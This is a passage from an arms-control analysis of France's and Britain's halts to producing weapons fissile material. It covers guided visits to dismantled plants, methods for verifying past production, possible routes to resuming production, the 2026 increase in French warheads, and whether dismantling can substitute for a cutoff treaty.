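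UP1 was more relevant, because it had separated plutonium until 1997. CEA's *Les mesures françaises complémentaires*, an exhibition panel from 2026, includes a photograph of ambassadors visiting the plant but does not identify which part they saw. Workers were still removing the most contaminated equipment by remote control, so the visitors could hardly have inspected the cells containing it up close.

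In September 2008 the two Célestins and Phénix, three reactors that had made plutonium for weapons, were still running at Marcoule, but none of them was on the visitors' route. Kanazaki mentions a reactor there that the CEA would not let her see, and that some people believed was identical to the Israeli reactor at Dimona, but she does not name it. The Célestins are the most likely candidates, since they used heavy water, as Dimona does, and did not close until that December.

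She also asked an official why France had stopped making fissile material. He answered, "Because we've stockpiled enough, though I can't say how much we have."

### A showroom inside the reactor

The visits persuaded the CEA to make G2 a permanent stop for guests. It turned the old fuel-loading platform, which faces the reactor block 20 metres above the ground, into a 300-square-metre exhibition called Escom G2. Bernard Bigot, the CEA's chairman, opened it on 21 April 2011. A guide leads groups of up to 30 people past displays on disarmament, dismantling, plutonium and uranium. The tour takes between 40 minutes and an hour. Volant and Garnier list state representatives, diplomats and journalists among the intended audience.

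The exhibits include compressors and diffuser tubes from Pierrelatte. Volant and Garnier describe these as spare parts that the plant never used, and do not say whether the tubes still contain barriers. These few parts are not enough to rebuild a plant that needed 2,096 stages, but they show that some of Pierrelatte's equipment was not destroyed. An inspector checking the dismantling would therefore have to ask about the spares as well as the machines that had run.

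### From "observe" to "verify"

French diplomats used the visits almost at once in the preparations for the review conference. On 13 May 2009 France submitted a working paper on the visits to the preparatory committee in New York, describing them in the title as "a concrete step". Two days later Eric Danon, the French ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, cited the visits and the ceiling on warheads to reporters as part of a policy of unilateral disarmament and transparency, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Mission of France on Preparatory Meeting* (2009).

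Sarkozy had invited experts to "observe" the dismantling, but by April 2010 France was claiming more. In the second of its two papers for the conference, France wrote that international experts had "verified" the dismantling, and that the visitors, including journalists, had been able to verify that it was irreversible.

Translation may explain some of this change. The French text of the CEA's 2026 panel uses the verb *constater*, which means to see or establish a fact for oneself, and a translator could reasonably choose either English word. Commentators had also used the stronger word from the start, when both the Carnegie Endowment and the Arms Control Association's *France Upgrades, Trims Nuclear Arsenal* described Sarkozy's offer as an invitation to verify.

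In arms control, however, verifying a state's declaration means testing it against evidence that the state does not fully control. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the visitors to Pierrelatte and Marcoule could choose their own route, take samples or examine operating records. France had allowed something closer to verification at its Pacific test site, where it says the international mission of 1996 to 1998 had unrestricted access.

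### What a guided visit can establish

The visits still provided good evidence about what the visitors were shown. A diffusion plant is far too big to hide from people standing in it, and diplomats from more than 40 countries, some of them rivals of France, would have noticed if the compressors had still been in place. France also could not have removed thousands of diffusers for the day and put them back afterwards.

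A visit shows the state of a plant only on that day, though. In February 2008, a month before Sarkozy's speech, North Korea let a small group of Western journalists, who had come to Pyongyang with the New York Philharmonic, watch workers disabling its reactor at Yongbyon. In April 2009 North Korea ended this openness and announced that it would restore the reactor. The journalists had reported correctly what they saw, but a disabled reactor can be repaired. The French plants had been taken apart much further, so a single visit to them was stronger evidence.

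Visitors also cannot tell from an empty hall where its contents went. At Pierrelatte, an inspector could have checked the CEA's bar-code records against the drums at the disposal site, but a guest on a tour had to rely on what the CEA said.

The hardest thing to check is that a state has no other plant. Satellites would probably detect a working diffusion plant, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, because it uses so much energy. Centrifuges use far less, which makes them harder to detect this way. After the discovery of Iraq's secret enrichment programme in 1991, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, under which states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear activities and inspectors can ask to visit almost any site. Most of the nuclear-weapon states accepted only a narrower version, which mainly covers exports. France already held so much material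 that there is no good reason to suspect it had a hidden plant, but a visit to Pierrelatte could not have ruled one out.

### How inspectors watch a closed plant

The IAEA divides plants that have stopped work into three categories. A shut-down plant still contains nuclear material and could restart. A closed-down plant still has its equipment, but the operator has removed the nuclear material. A plant is decommissioned for safeguards purposes once it meets the test on which O'Sullivan based his threshold of practical irreversibility.

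Inspectors decide when a plant has reached that point by using a list of essential equipment for that type of plant. They check that the critical items are gone and account for the hold-up, the nuclear material left in pipes and vessels. Accounting for this material can keep a plant under inspection for years. At the end of 2006 the IAEA was still safeguarding WAK, a German reprocessing plant being dismantled, because some of its liquid waste contained nuclear material. By that standard UP1, with its large backlog of old waste, would probably have stayed under inspection long after the visits.

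Until a plant qualifies as decommissioned, inspectors need to know only that nobody has restarted it. In its 2008 report the Panel described several ways to find out at a reprocessing plant:

- Cameras and radiation sensors can watch the pools where used fuel would arrive.
- Seals can immobilise the machine that cuts up the fuel, or block the channel leading to it.
- Flow sensors can detect liquid moving through the tanks, or fresh solvent entering the plant.
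- Air samples can reveal krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when fuel dissolves.

The Panel thought that two or three such measures would normally be enough. For most closed plants of any type, it recommended disabling key equipment, sealing it and sending inspectors every one to three years. This is much less expensive than inspecting a working plant, and accepting it would have placed little burden on France.

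The United States and Russia had already agreed to similar visits in September 1997. Under that agreement, each may visit the other's shut-down plutonium reactors once a year. The agreement listed 14 American reactors and 10 Russian ones that had already closed. In the first year of monitoring, inspectors could spend up to five days and 30 person-days at each reactor. After that, the limit was four days and 16 person-days a year at each site.

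The limits are modest. A one-day tour by more than 40 diplomats amounts to over 40 person-days. The American and Russian inspectors, however, had the right to come back. They photographed control rooms, pumps, water pipes and the rooms where fuel left the reactor, so that the next team could look for changes, and later they put seals on a few key points. At Pierrelatte and Marcoule, the CEA took the published photographs itself, and Kanazaki could not take any. The 1997 agreement also ends the monitoring of a reactor only when both governments have decided that its dismantling is irreversible, whereas France made that judgement about its own plants.

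These inspections make it hard to defend France's claim, in its first paper of April 2010, that it was the only nuclear-weapon state to have opened its former production plants "to the international community". The claim holds if a visit by one rival's inspectors does not count as such an opening. But the American and Russian inspectors had stronger rights than anyone who toured Marcoule, and Britain had put Calder Hall under safeguards in 1996, while it was still running.

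### Reading the graphite

Even thorough monitoring of closed plants covers only the present. To check how much fissile material a state has made, inspectors have to reconstruct past production, which they can do from the physical traces it left. Specialists call this nuclear archaeology. The best-developed technique is the graphite sampling that researchers tried at Trawsfynydd. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* (2009) describes how it works.

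Even very pure graphite contains traces of boron. Natural boron has about four atoms of boron-11 for each atom of boron-10. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and turns into other elements, while boron-11 hardly absorbs any, so the ratio of boron-11 to boron-10 rises as the reactor runs. The total number of neutrons that passed through a sample with ratio R is roughly proportional to ln(R/4). A ratio of 8 means that half of the boron-10 has gone, and a ratio of 16 means that three quarters has gone, which takes twice as many neutrons. In a core that ran for many years, there may be too little boron-10 left to measure, so analysts use elements that change more slowly, such as titanium.

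The neutrons that changed the boron also turned uranium-238 in the nearby fuel into plutonium. Analysts can therefore use the ratios and a computer model of the core to estimate how much plutonium the reactor made in total. They need 50 to 100 samples from well-chosen places, and they need to know at least the arrangement and volume of the fuel. Design details and operating records improve the estimate.

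The Panel expected the method to be accurate to within 3 to 7%. At Trawsfynydd the analysts put their uncertainty at about 5%, and their estimate differed from the recorded production by much less than that. American scientists also tried the method on reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, and, with Russian colleagues, on three reactors at Seversk, in Siberia. By 2009 nobody had published figures from those tests.

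If G2 ran at 250 megawatts for 300 days a year over 22 years, it made roughly 1.65 tonnes of plutonium. At this accuracy, an estimate of that total could be off by 3 to 7%, or about 50 to 115 kilograms, enough for 12 to 29 warheads at 4 kilograms each. Samples from the three cores therefore could not prove that France had hidden nothing. But they could considerably reduce the uncertainty in outsiders' estimate of the French military stock, which is now a tonne, or about 250 warheads' worth.

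The method gives only the total plutonium made in the reactor, across all grades. Reprocessing normally loses 1 or 2% of it, and inspectors would need operating records to tell how much of the plutonium from G2 and G3, which also generated electricity, was weapon-grade. The method does not work on the Célestins, which had no graphite core, and in 2009 the Panel called for research into an equivalent for heavy-water reactors. Dismantling the Célestins' vessels may destroy any evidence the metal contains.

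The Panel urged states to preserve the cores of closed reactors until international teams had sampled them. France has so far done this unintentionally, because it lacks a disposal site. The cores still standing at Marcoule make the closure look less final, but they benefit disarmament because they may be the best independent record of what the reactors produced.

### What the crushed barriers could have told

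At Pierrelatte, by contrast, the CEA crushed the barriers, which was the best proof that the plant would never run again but also destroyed physical evidence. The deposits on a barrier reflected the enrichment of the gas that had passed through it. While the diffusers were still in place, an inspector with samples from each unit could have learned how far France had enriched uranium at each point in the cascade, and perhaps when. After the crushing, the engineers mixed rubble from all four units in the same drums, which blended the deposits.

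The loss is smaller than it seems, because enrichment equipment is a poor guide to how much HEU a plant has made. The International Panel on Fissile Materials found nothing in the structure of such plants that corresponds clearly to their total output, in the way that the boron ratio in reactor graphite does. Traces on equipment can also mislead. In the mid-1990s American experts analysed five samples from two US diffusion plants to find out what foreign inspectors might learn. Three came from the plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which had made uranium enriched to as much as 97% until 1992, yet none of the five contained any HEU. They did contain traces of plutonium, which had arrived with uranium recovered from reactor fuel, and the analysts could tell it was weapon-grade.

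The tails, the depleted uranium that an enrichment plant leaves as waste, provide better evidence. Natural uranium contains about 0.0055% of a third isotope, uranium-234. Enrichment concentrates it in the product along with uranium-235, and the amount left in the tails depends on how highly enriched the product was. Inspectors can therefore usually tell from a cylinder of tails whether the plant was making reactor fuel or HEU at the time, and they can date the uranium from its decay products. If they also know how much natural uranium went in, they can estimate how much HEU came out.

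Tails are also hard to conceal. Making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium leaves about 217 kilograms of tails, if the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235. The 25 tonnes of HEU that the Panel thinks France holds for military use would therefore have left more than 5,400 tonnes. The French case would be harder to check than most, because after 1982 the upper units must have started from already enriched uranium, so some of the tails may have come from another plant. The uranium-234 content of natural uranium also varies from mine to mine.

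South Africa is the best precedent. In 1990 it closed the plant that had made HEU for its bombs, and by September 1992 it had removed the high-enrichment equipment. The IAEA could still examine South Africa's declaration by auditing the plant's historical records and measuring many samples of nuclear material. It found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete. South Africa had a small programme with a simple design, and its staff cooperated.

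France could still allow a similar check at Pierrelatte. If the CEA has kept the plant's operating records, its tails, and the measurements of each diffuser that Behar and colleagues described, inspectors would have more evidence than the rubble in the drums.

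## Could France or Britain make weapons material again?

The plants that made weapons material for Britain and France will almost certainly never run again. But both countries still enrich uranium for power stations, and France still separates plutonium from reactor fuel, so they could resume production by other means. Neither government currently needs more material for its warheads, and that probably restrains them more than any technical obstacle.

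### Restarting the old plants

Patrick O'Sullivan, who proposed the threshold of practical irreversibility, explains that an owner cannot bring back a plant that has passed it because essential parts are missing, their suppliers have gone, the plant no longer has a licence and the people who ran it have left. He found that no such plant has ever returned to service.

This record is less conclusive than it seems, because few owners probably wanted to restart their plants. States usually dismantle a plant when it is obsolete or when they have enough of its product, and both were true of Pierrelatte. Owners have revived plants that had not reached the threshold. North Korea restarted its disabled Yongbyon reactor in 2013. In August 2025 the US nuclear regulator allowed Holtec to return Palisades, a Michigan power reactor closed in 2022, to operating status. In both cases the main equipment was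 still in place.

To restore the Pierrelatte plant, France would have to manufacture thousands of diffusers and their barriers for a technology it has abandoned. Its civil diffusion plant next door, which closed in 2012, used roughly 50 times as much electricity as the centrifuges that replaced it for the same amount of enrichment. To produce plutonium at Marcoule again, France would have to build a reactor. A French government that wanted a dedicated plant would therefore start again with a modern design.

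Past projects give some idea of how long it takes to bring a new enrichment plant into production. Pierrelatte began producing HEU in 1967, seven years after construction started. Areva began building Georges Besse II, the centrifuge plant that supplies French power stations, in 2006, and the plant produced its first enriched uranium in 2011. Converting an existing plant would probably be quicker.

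### Enriching uranium at Tricastin

The Georges Besse II enrichment plant stands beside the old military plant at Tricastin. Orano, the state-controlled company that took over Areva's fuel business, puts the plant's capacity at 7.5 million separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year. Making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, so a tonne would take less than 3% of the plant's annual capacity.

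The plant could not simply switch to HEU. Orano has connected its centrifuges in cascades that produce uranium enriched to a few per cent. To enrich it further, operators would have to feed the product back through the cascades several times or connect the centrifuges differently. They would also need new precautions against an accidental chain reaction, because a pipe or container that is safe with reactor fuel may be dangerous with HEU. France has published no estimate of how long this would take.

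The legal obstacles are more serious. The centrifuge technology came from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German consortium. In 2005 the four governments signed a treaty at Cardiff that gave France access to the technology and limits it to peaceful purposes. This condition covers every centrifuge in the plant. To make uranium for warheads there, France would have to break the treaty or persuade the other three governments to change it. One of them is Germany, which President Macron now wants as a key partner in his plans for nuclear deterrence in Europe.

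Much of the uranium also comes with conditions. Countries such as Australia and Canada sell it only for peaceful use, and their agreements cover the enriched product and any plutonium that later forms in it. France would need uranium free of such conditions, perhaps from its own mines, the last of which closed in 2001. Making a tonne of HEU takes about 218 tonnes of natural uranium, only around 3% of what French power stations use in a year.

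### Making new plutonium

France has two large reprocessing plants at La Hague, UP2 and UP3, which separate plutonium from spent fuel as UP1 did. They could produce weapon-grade plutonium if they received suitable fuel, but EDF normally leaves fuel in its power reactors too long for the plutonium to be weapon-grade.

EDF could take the fuel out after a few months instead. It has to shut down and open its reactors to refuel them, so it would lose electricity each time and discard barely used fuel. Outsiders would probably notice, since the French grid operator publishes the output of individual reactors.

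France has used civil reactors to make weapons plutonium before. Phénix was especially suitable because it was a fast breeder, and the uranium blanket around its core caught escaping neutrons. Plutonium formed slowly in the blanket, so operators could remove it before much of it turned into plutonium-240. Phénix made 340 kilograms for the weapons programme, enough for 85 warheads at 4 kilograms each. The reactor has since closed, and France has no other fast reactor.

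Reprocessing plants take a long time to replace. Orano plans a successor to the La Hague plants for about 2045, although a plant built only for weapons could be much smaller. Britain has fewer options than France because Sellafield's last reprocessing plant closed in 2022. Britain would have to build another to separate new plutonium on an industrial scale.

### The civil plutonium stock

France would not need to make new plutonium for weapons if it were willing to use its civil stock. At the end of 2023 it owned 96.25 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, enough for about 12,000 bombs by the IAEA's rough measure of 8 kilograms each.

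Most of this plutonium is poor material for a modern warhead. It contains a lot of plutonium-240. It also contains plutonium-241, half of which decays in about 14 years into americium-241, which emits gamma radiation. Chemists can remove the americium but not the plutonium-240, which is chemically identical to the rest of the plutonium.

Weapon designers can work around these problems, but French designers would struggle to prove that they had succeeded. They can no longer conduct nuclear tests, and their data come from past explosions, most of which presumably used weapon-grade plutonium. A president who wanted more warheads would therefore have good reason to prefer the old military stock.

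France could stretch its military plutonium by blending in some civil plutonium. The United States blended plutonium in the 1980s, mixing material very low in plutonium-240 with material that contained too much of it. If French military plutonium contains 5% plutonium-240 and the civil plutonium 25%, a mixture of nine parts military to one part civil would contain 7%, about the limit that designers prefer. Six tonnes of military plutonium would then become about 6.7 tonnes, enough for nearly 170 extra warheads. The true percentages are secret, so this calculation only indicates the scale.

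Two smaller stocks would be of little use. La Hague stores 14.45 tonnes of foreign plutonium, nearly all of it Japanese, which France would have to seize from its customers. France also has 3.8 tonnes of unirradiated civil HEU. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks a significant fraction of France's civil HEU came from the United States and Russia as fuel for research reactors, so that material probably carries peaceful-use conditions too.

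### What inspectors could do

Euratom checks that civil nuclear material in France is used as its owner declared. But the Euratom treaty exempts material intended for defence, and the IAEA inspects French plants only under a voluntary agreement. France could therefore move some material from civil to military use without violating the NPT, which does not forbid the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from making more weapons material.

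Doing this secretly would be difficult. France declares its civil plutonium to the IAEA every year, so other governments could see if several tonnes went missing. Euratom inspectors would also notice if they lost access to part of La Hague or Georges Besse II. Discovery would damage France's relations with its partners and uranium suppliers, although no treaty bans production.

### Macron's order for more warheads

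In a speech at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany on 2 March 2026, Emmanuel Macron said that he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads (Macron, 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). His reasons included Russia's war in Ukraine, China's rapid build-up, better missile defences and the risk that several adversaries might act together. According to *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS, this is the first increase since 1992.

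Macron did not say how many warheads he wanted, and he announced that France would stop publishing figures for its arsenal. Outsiders can therefore no longer compare the arsenal's size with the material available for it. Macron denied entering an arms race and said that France did not need to match its rivals' numbers. Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz (2026), in *Macron’s Nuclear Gamble*, nevertheless argue that the new policy effectively abandons strict sufficiency. That principle never set a number, so it is perhaps fairer to say that Macron used its flexibility.

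### How many warheads could the stock supply?

Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, has given an assurance that material from old warheads will be enough for the new ones, and the available figures support this. The Panel estimates that France has about 102 tonnes of separated plutonium of all kinds. Subtracting the 96.25 tonnes of civil plutonium leaves 5.75 tonnes, enough for some 1,400 warheads at 4 kilograms each. But the 102 tonnes already includes the Panel's own estimate of about 6 tonnes for weapons, so the subtraction is not an independent check.

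*France can use its existing stock of fissile materials* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates 1.2 tonnes of plutonium and 5 tonnes of HEU for 300 French warheads, or about 4 kilograms of plutonium and 17 kilograms of HEU each. The panel's 2008 allowance for American and Russian arsenals, which included working stock, was higher, at 5 kilograms of plutonium and 30 kilograms of HEU per warhead. The table shows how many warheads France could supply under each assumption.

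| Material | Estimated stock (tonnes) | Warheads at the 2026 amounts | Warheads at the 2008 amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 5–7 | 1,250–1,750 | 1,000–1,400 |
| HEU | 19–31 | 1,140–1,860 | 630–1,030 |

Even on the most cautious assumptions, France could have about 630 warheads without producing more fissile material. That is more than twice the 300 it had before the increase, and enough to return to its Cold War maximum of about 600. On those assumptions, it would run short of HEU before plutonium. France can keep its HEU for warheads because its submarines now run on low-enriched uranium.

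An extra 100 warheads would need about 0.4 tonnes of plutonium and 1.7 tonnes of HEU, a small part of either stock. Macron's order therefore gives France little reason to resume production. It does show that an arsenal can still grow thirty years after production stops.

### Turning old material into new warheads

A country with enough plutonium in store still needs the ability to make warheads from it. When France retires a weapon, workers take it apart at a military site, either Île Longue for submarine weapons or Valduc in Burgundy for those carried by aircraft. The CEA's military branch then dismantles the components at its own centres, according to testimony at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. To use the material again, specialists have to purify it where necessary, shape it into new parts and check them.

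Valduc is central to designing, producing and maintaining French warheads, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Time for Strategic Clarity*. In October 2026, Cartier asked in *Les cocottes de Valduc peuvent-elles fournir suffisamment de matières* whether the site could supply enough material for the larger arsenal. Tonnage estimates alone cannot settle this, because much depends on how fast Valduc can work and on the condition of its stock.

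A country with plenty of plutonium can still struggle to make warheads, as the United States has shown. It has tens of tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, but it lost its ability to make large numbers of plutonium cores when the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado stopped production in 1989. It did not complete the first core of its new production programme until October 2024, and it is still working towards a target of 80 a year. France has never stopped making warheads for so long, so its difficulties should be smaller. But if the French increase runs into trouble, the cause is more likely to be a shortage of workshops and skilled staff than of plutonium, so reopening a reactor would probably not help.

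### Tritium from a power station

France does need new tritium. The Célestin reactors closed at the end of 2009, and because tritium decays quickly, only about 38% of what existed then will remain by the end of 2026. Technicians can recover tritium from old warheads and purify it, although Vautrin said that it cannot be recycled like uranium and plutonium. Only new production can replace the part that has decayed.

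The quantities of tritium are small. If each warhead contains 4 grams, a common assumption among outside analysts, 300 warheads contain 1.2 kilograms and lose about 66 grams a year to radioactive decay.

The then armed forces minister announced the replacement on 18 March 2024 at Civaux, a two-reactor EDF power station in western France. The Ministère des Armées says officials had been studying the idea since the 1990s, when the Célestins were still running.

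Under the plan described in EDF (2024), the CEA supplies rods containing lithium-6 in a ceramic, sealed inside two layers of metal. When a neutron strikes a lithium-6 nucleus, the nucleus splits into tritium and helium. Each reactor holds 205 fuel assemblies, and each assembly has 25 narrow tubes that can take control rods. Only 73 assemblies contain control rods, so EDF can put the lithium rods into tubes in some of the other 132. EDF inserts and removes the lithium rods when it refuels the reactor, then returns them to the CEA, which extracts the tritium elsewhere.

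The trial began in the second reactor in summer 2025 and will last one 18-month operating cycle, according to Gazette nucléaire (2025), a bulletin by French scientists critical of the nuclear industry. The rods will then spend one or two more cycles in a cooling pool. According to the bulletin, extraction will probably take place at Valduc, at more than 1,000 °C, and industrial production could begin around 2029 or 2030 if the regulator agrees. About a third of the tritium from 2009 will be left by 2030.

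EDF calls Civaux a backup to means the state already has, which it does not identify, so the arsenal may not depend entirely on Civaux. Macron said that the national tritium programme had been consolidated and would let France continue producing nuclear weapons in complete independence.

Making tritium does not break the halt, but Civaux shows how easily a French civil plant can take on military work. EDF says that the power station will keep its civil status and that no military production will take place there. The second claim holds only if "production" is defined narrowly, because the tritium forms inside the reactor and the CEA only has to extract it.

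The United States also makes tritium in power reactors, but it keeps civil and military uses further apart. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes in *France to produce tritium for nuclear weapons in EDF civilian nuclear reactors* (2024) that US policy bars reactors that make tritium from using uranium enriched at civil plants, so they run on diluted military HEU instead. If France ran Civaux on ordinary EDF fuel, peaceful-use conditions would apply to the enrichment work and perhaps to the uranium. France's partners could then ask whether those conditions allow it to make tritium for warheads.

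The Gazette also reports that EDF and the CEA plan to make plutonium-238 at Civaux. They want it for the neutron sources that help to start new power reactors, not for warheads. Plutonium-238 gives off so much heat that the IAEA does not apply safeguards to plutonium containing more than 80% of it.

### Is the French moratorium still in force?

Vautrin's statement is the clearest official indication that France intends to keep its halt, although she did not promise that the halt would be permanent. A brochure by the Ministère des Armées lists three changes in his speech: a larger arsenal, a bigger role for European allies and more conventional support for deterrence. A return to fissile material production is not among them, but the brochure is only a summary, so the omission is weaker evidence than Vautrin's statement.

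The United States still seems to regard the British and French halts as in force, since it recently named China as the only one of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium.

Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz doubt that Macron's offer to European allies will survive the 2027 election. The next president could just as easily cancel the increase in the arsenal as extend it, but would have to want well over 600 warheads before a shortage of material became a plausible reason to resume production.

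### Britain's warheads and submarine fuel

Britain raised the limit on its arsenal before France did. In 2010 it planned to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. The Integrated Review of March 2021, a government paper on defence and foreign policy, raised the ceiling to 260, and the government stopped publishing the number of operational warheads. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised £15 billion for the warhead programme before the next election. Britain also decided that month to buy twelve F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, but the bombs will not need British fissile material.

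Britain has enough plutonium for the new ceiling of 260 warheads. At 4 kilograms each, they would need about one tonne, and Britain kept 3.2 tonnes for weapons in 1998. It also has a huge stock of civil plutonium, but in January 2025 the government decided to immobilise it in a solid form suitable for disposal, which would make it much harder to recover.

Britain uses highly enriched uranium (HEU) to fuel submarines as well as in warheads. If British warheads contain as much HEU as the Panel assumes for French ones, 260 of them would need about 4.3 of the 21.9 tonnes that Britain declared in 1998. That would leave 17.6 tonnes to fuel the submarine fleet since then. Demand is likely to rise, because in its 2025 review Britain planned for up to twelve new attack submarines in addition to the four missile submarines under construction, and it will also build the reactors for Australia's new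 submarines. The United States, which used to supply Britain with HEU, no longer makes it.

This probably explains why Britain turned to Urenco for defence reactor fuel in June 2026. With Urenco's help, it would not have to develop the technology from scratch. The Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands signed in 1970 when they set up the consortium, forbids Urenco to make weapon-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. Submarine fuel is not a weapon, so Britain can argue that the treaty allows it. The Dutch and German governments would still have a say.

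British submarine reactors have used uranium enriched to about the same level as the uranium in warheads. If the new fuel is similar, the plant that makes it could also make weapons material, and inspectors would struggle to tell fuel from weapons material without seeing where the uranium went. Britain could then regain an ability it last used in 1962 without contradicting Hurd's statement.

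## Can physical irreversibility stand in for a treaty?

Dismantling can serve some of the purposes of a treaty. It can delay a return to production by years, while most arms control treaties let a party leave after a few months' notice. But it gives other states no right to inspect, and it has no effect on states that want to keep producing. France never offered it as a substitute. Its April 2010 paper calling the dismantling irreversible also described negotiations on a cutoff treaty as a priority.

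The case for substitution still deserves a hearing, because a government can take apart its own plants without waiting for anyone, and the states in Geneva have failed to negotiate a treaty for over thirty years. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. States want a production treaty because it would make a return to production unlikely, slow and visible.
2. Dismantling a state's plants makes its return to production unlikely, slow and visible.
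3. A dismantled plant therefore does a treaty's work.

Bourgois came close to this position in 1998, when she told other NPT members that production could not physically resume at Pierrelatte and Marcoule.

### Testing the premises

A state can cap its own production by dismantling its plants, but that does not commit other states to do the same. In a 1999 volume from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Rebecca Stevens noted that four of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had already announced an end to production. She still thought a treaty was necessary to bring in every state capable of making weapons material, put a legal cap on production and let inspectors verify civil production in all of them.

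The second premise is strongest on delay. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) estimates how long each step towards disarmament would delay a state that later tried to rearm. Destroying or disabling all its military enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and plutonium reactors would delay it by about five years, or less if it had a significant civil nuclear industry. If it destroyed its civil plants as well, making a few dozen weapons would take five to ten years longer, perhaps more.

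These figures are the judgement of three specialists, and they apply to a state that has already destroyed its warhead cores and disposed of its weapons material. France has done neither, and it has civil plants it could use. On this reckoning, dismantling has therefore delayed any new French production by less than five years and has not delayed new warheads at all.

The likelihood of a return to production depends on more than equipment. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, separates a state's capacity to reverse a decision from its intention to do so. Dismantling reduces capacity. It affects intention only indirectly, by making a restart harder, so that a government needs a stronger reason to attempt one. A treaty does not change capacity but is meant to influence intention, by making a change of policy a breach that other states can punish. A sufficiently determined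 government could resume production in either case.

Whether other states would notice renewed production depends on where they are looking. Mayhew and colleagues point out that inspectors can often confirm that equipment is absent more easily than they can check that a working plant is staying within limits. An empty hall at Pierrelatte needs less watching than a plant that is supposed to enrich uranium to no more than 4%. But they also warn that confirming an absence across a whole country is very difficult. Dismantling makes renewed production visible at the old site, but a government is least likely to attempt it there.

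Even if both premises were true of France, the conclusion would not follow for a group of rivals. Two hostile states might each be willing to stop production if the other did, but neither would want to dismantle its plants first, because it would lose its only bargaining chip and might get nothing in return. A treaty could get both to stop on the same day, which neither could achieve by demolishing its own plants.

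### Comparing them by function

Britain's 1998 arrangement lies between a treaty and the French approach. Britain put its remaining reprocessing and enrichment under international safeguards but kept the right to resume production outside safeguards. The table compares all three, assuming the treaty follows the 1995 mandate.

| Function | Cutoff treaty | French dismantling | British safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
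| Legal duty | Not to produce for weapons | None | To give notice before withdrawing material |
| Duration | Until a party withdraws | Until France builds or converts a plant | Until Britain uses its reserved right |
| Inspection | By right | By invitation | By right, while safeguards apply |
| Civil plants | Enrichment and reprocessing, at least | Unaffected | Enrichment and reprocessing |
| Secret plants | Covered if states accept challenge inspections | Not covered | Not covered |
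| Reciprocity | Every party stops | None | None |
| States bound | All parties | None in law | Britain, in part |
| After a breach | Complaint, sanctions or withdrawal by others | No legal breach to complain of | Inspectors lose access, which warns other states |

Several features of a cutoff treaty depend on negotiations that have not begun. Lewis Dunn, another contributor to the UNIDIR volume, described two ways to verify a cutoff. A comprehensive system would bring all the civil nuclear activities of the nuclear-weapon states under routine inspection, as the NPT already does for states without nuclear weapons. A narrower one would monitor declared enrichment and plutonium plants, including closed ones, and rely on challenge inspections to find secret plants. Dunn preferred the narrower system because he expected the comprehensive one to put off India, Israel, Pakistan and China. He also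 thought the treaty might have to enter into force before all the key states had joined.

A treaty could therefore begin with the same weakness as dismantling, since only willing states would take part. Its advantage is that it could make some states willing by guaranteeing that others had also stopped production.

Britain's practice after 1998 resembled Dunn's narrower system, but it covered only one country and had no challenge inspections. All five nuclear-weapon states had offered the IAEA access to some civil plants, but the offers varied widely and the agency inspected only a sample. Britain's pledge went further than these offers, but it was not a lasting obligation.

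Britain and France also reassured other states in different ways. Britain could have resumed production quickly but would have found it hard to hide, so its approach would do more to reassure a state worried about a secret programme. The French approach would do more for a state worried about a sudden breakout, because restarting production at the old sites would take years, although no inspector has a right to enter them. The British arrangement now matters much less for plutonium, because Sellafield's last reprocessing plant has closed, but it is still important for enrichment.

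A treaty's formal penalties for a breach would be weak against France or Britain. The IAEA can detect and report violations but cannot punish them. In a serious case it refers the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto. Mayhew and colleagues cite the researcher Ian Anthony's warning that the Council could not act if one of the five were accused.

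The stronger deterrent to resuming production is that other states might do the same. A party that broke a cutoff treaty would have only a brief advantage before its rivals followed. This deterrent does not apply to France's halt. No state stopped production in exchange for the dismantling of Pierrelatte, so none could withdraw a concession if France started again.

### Leaving a treaty

The best argument for preferring dismantling is that governments can and do leave treaties. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are, but no court or committee has to agree with the explanation.

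North Korea did not wait even that long. It had given notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal shortly before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving almost at once, arguing that it had already served its notice ten years earlier. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, call this reasoning somewhat spurious, but other states could not hold North Korea to the rest of the notice period.

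The United States has also used treaty withdrawal clauses. In December 2001 it gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and left the following June. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which it and the Soviet Union had given up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The treaty had a commission for such disputes, but Mayhew and colleagues write that the two governments failed to use it properly. The governments argued at a high political level and then in public until the treaty collapsed.

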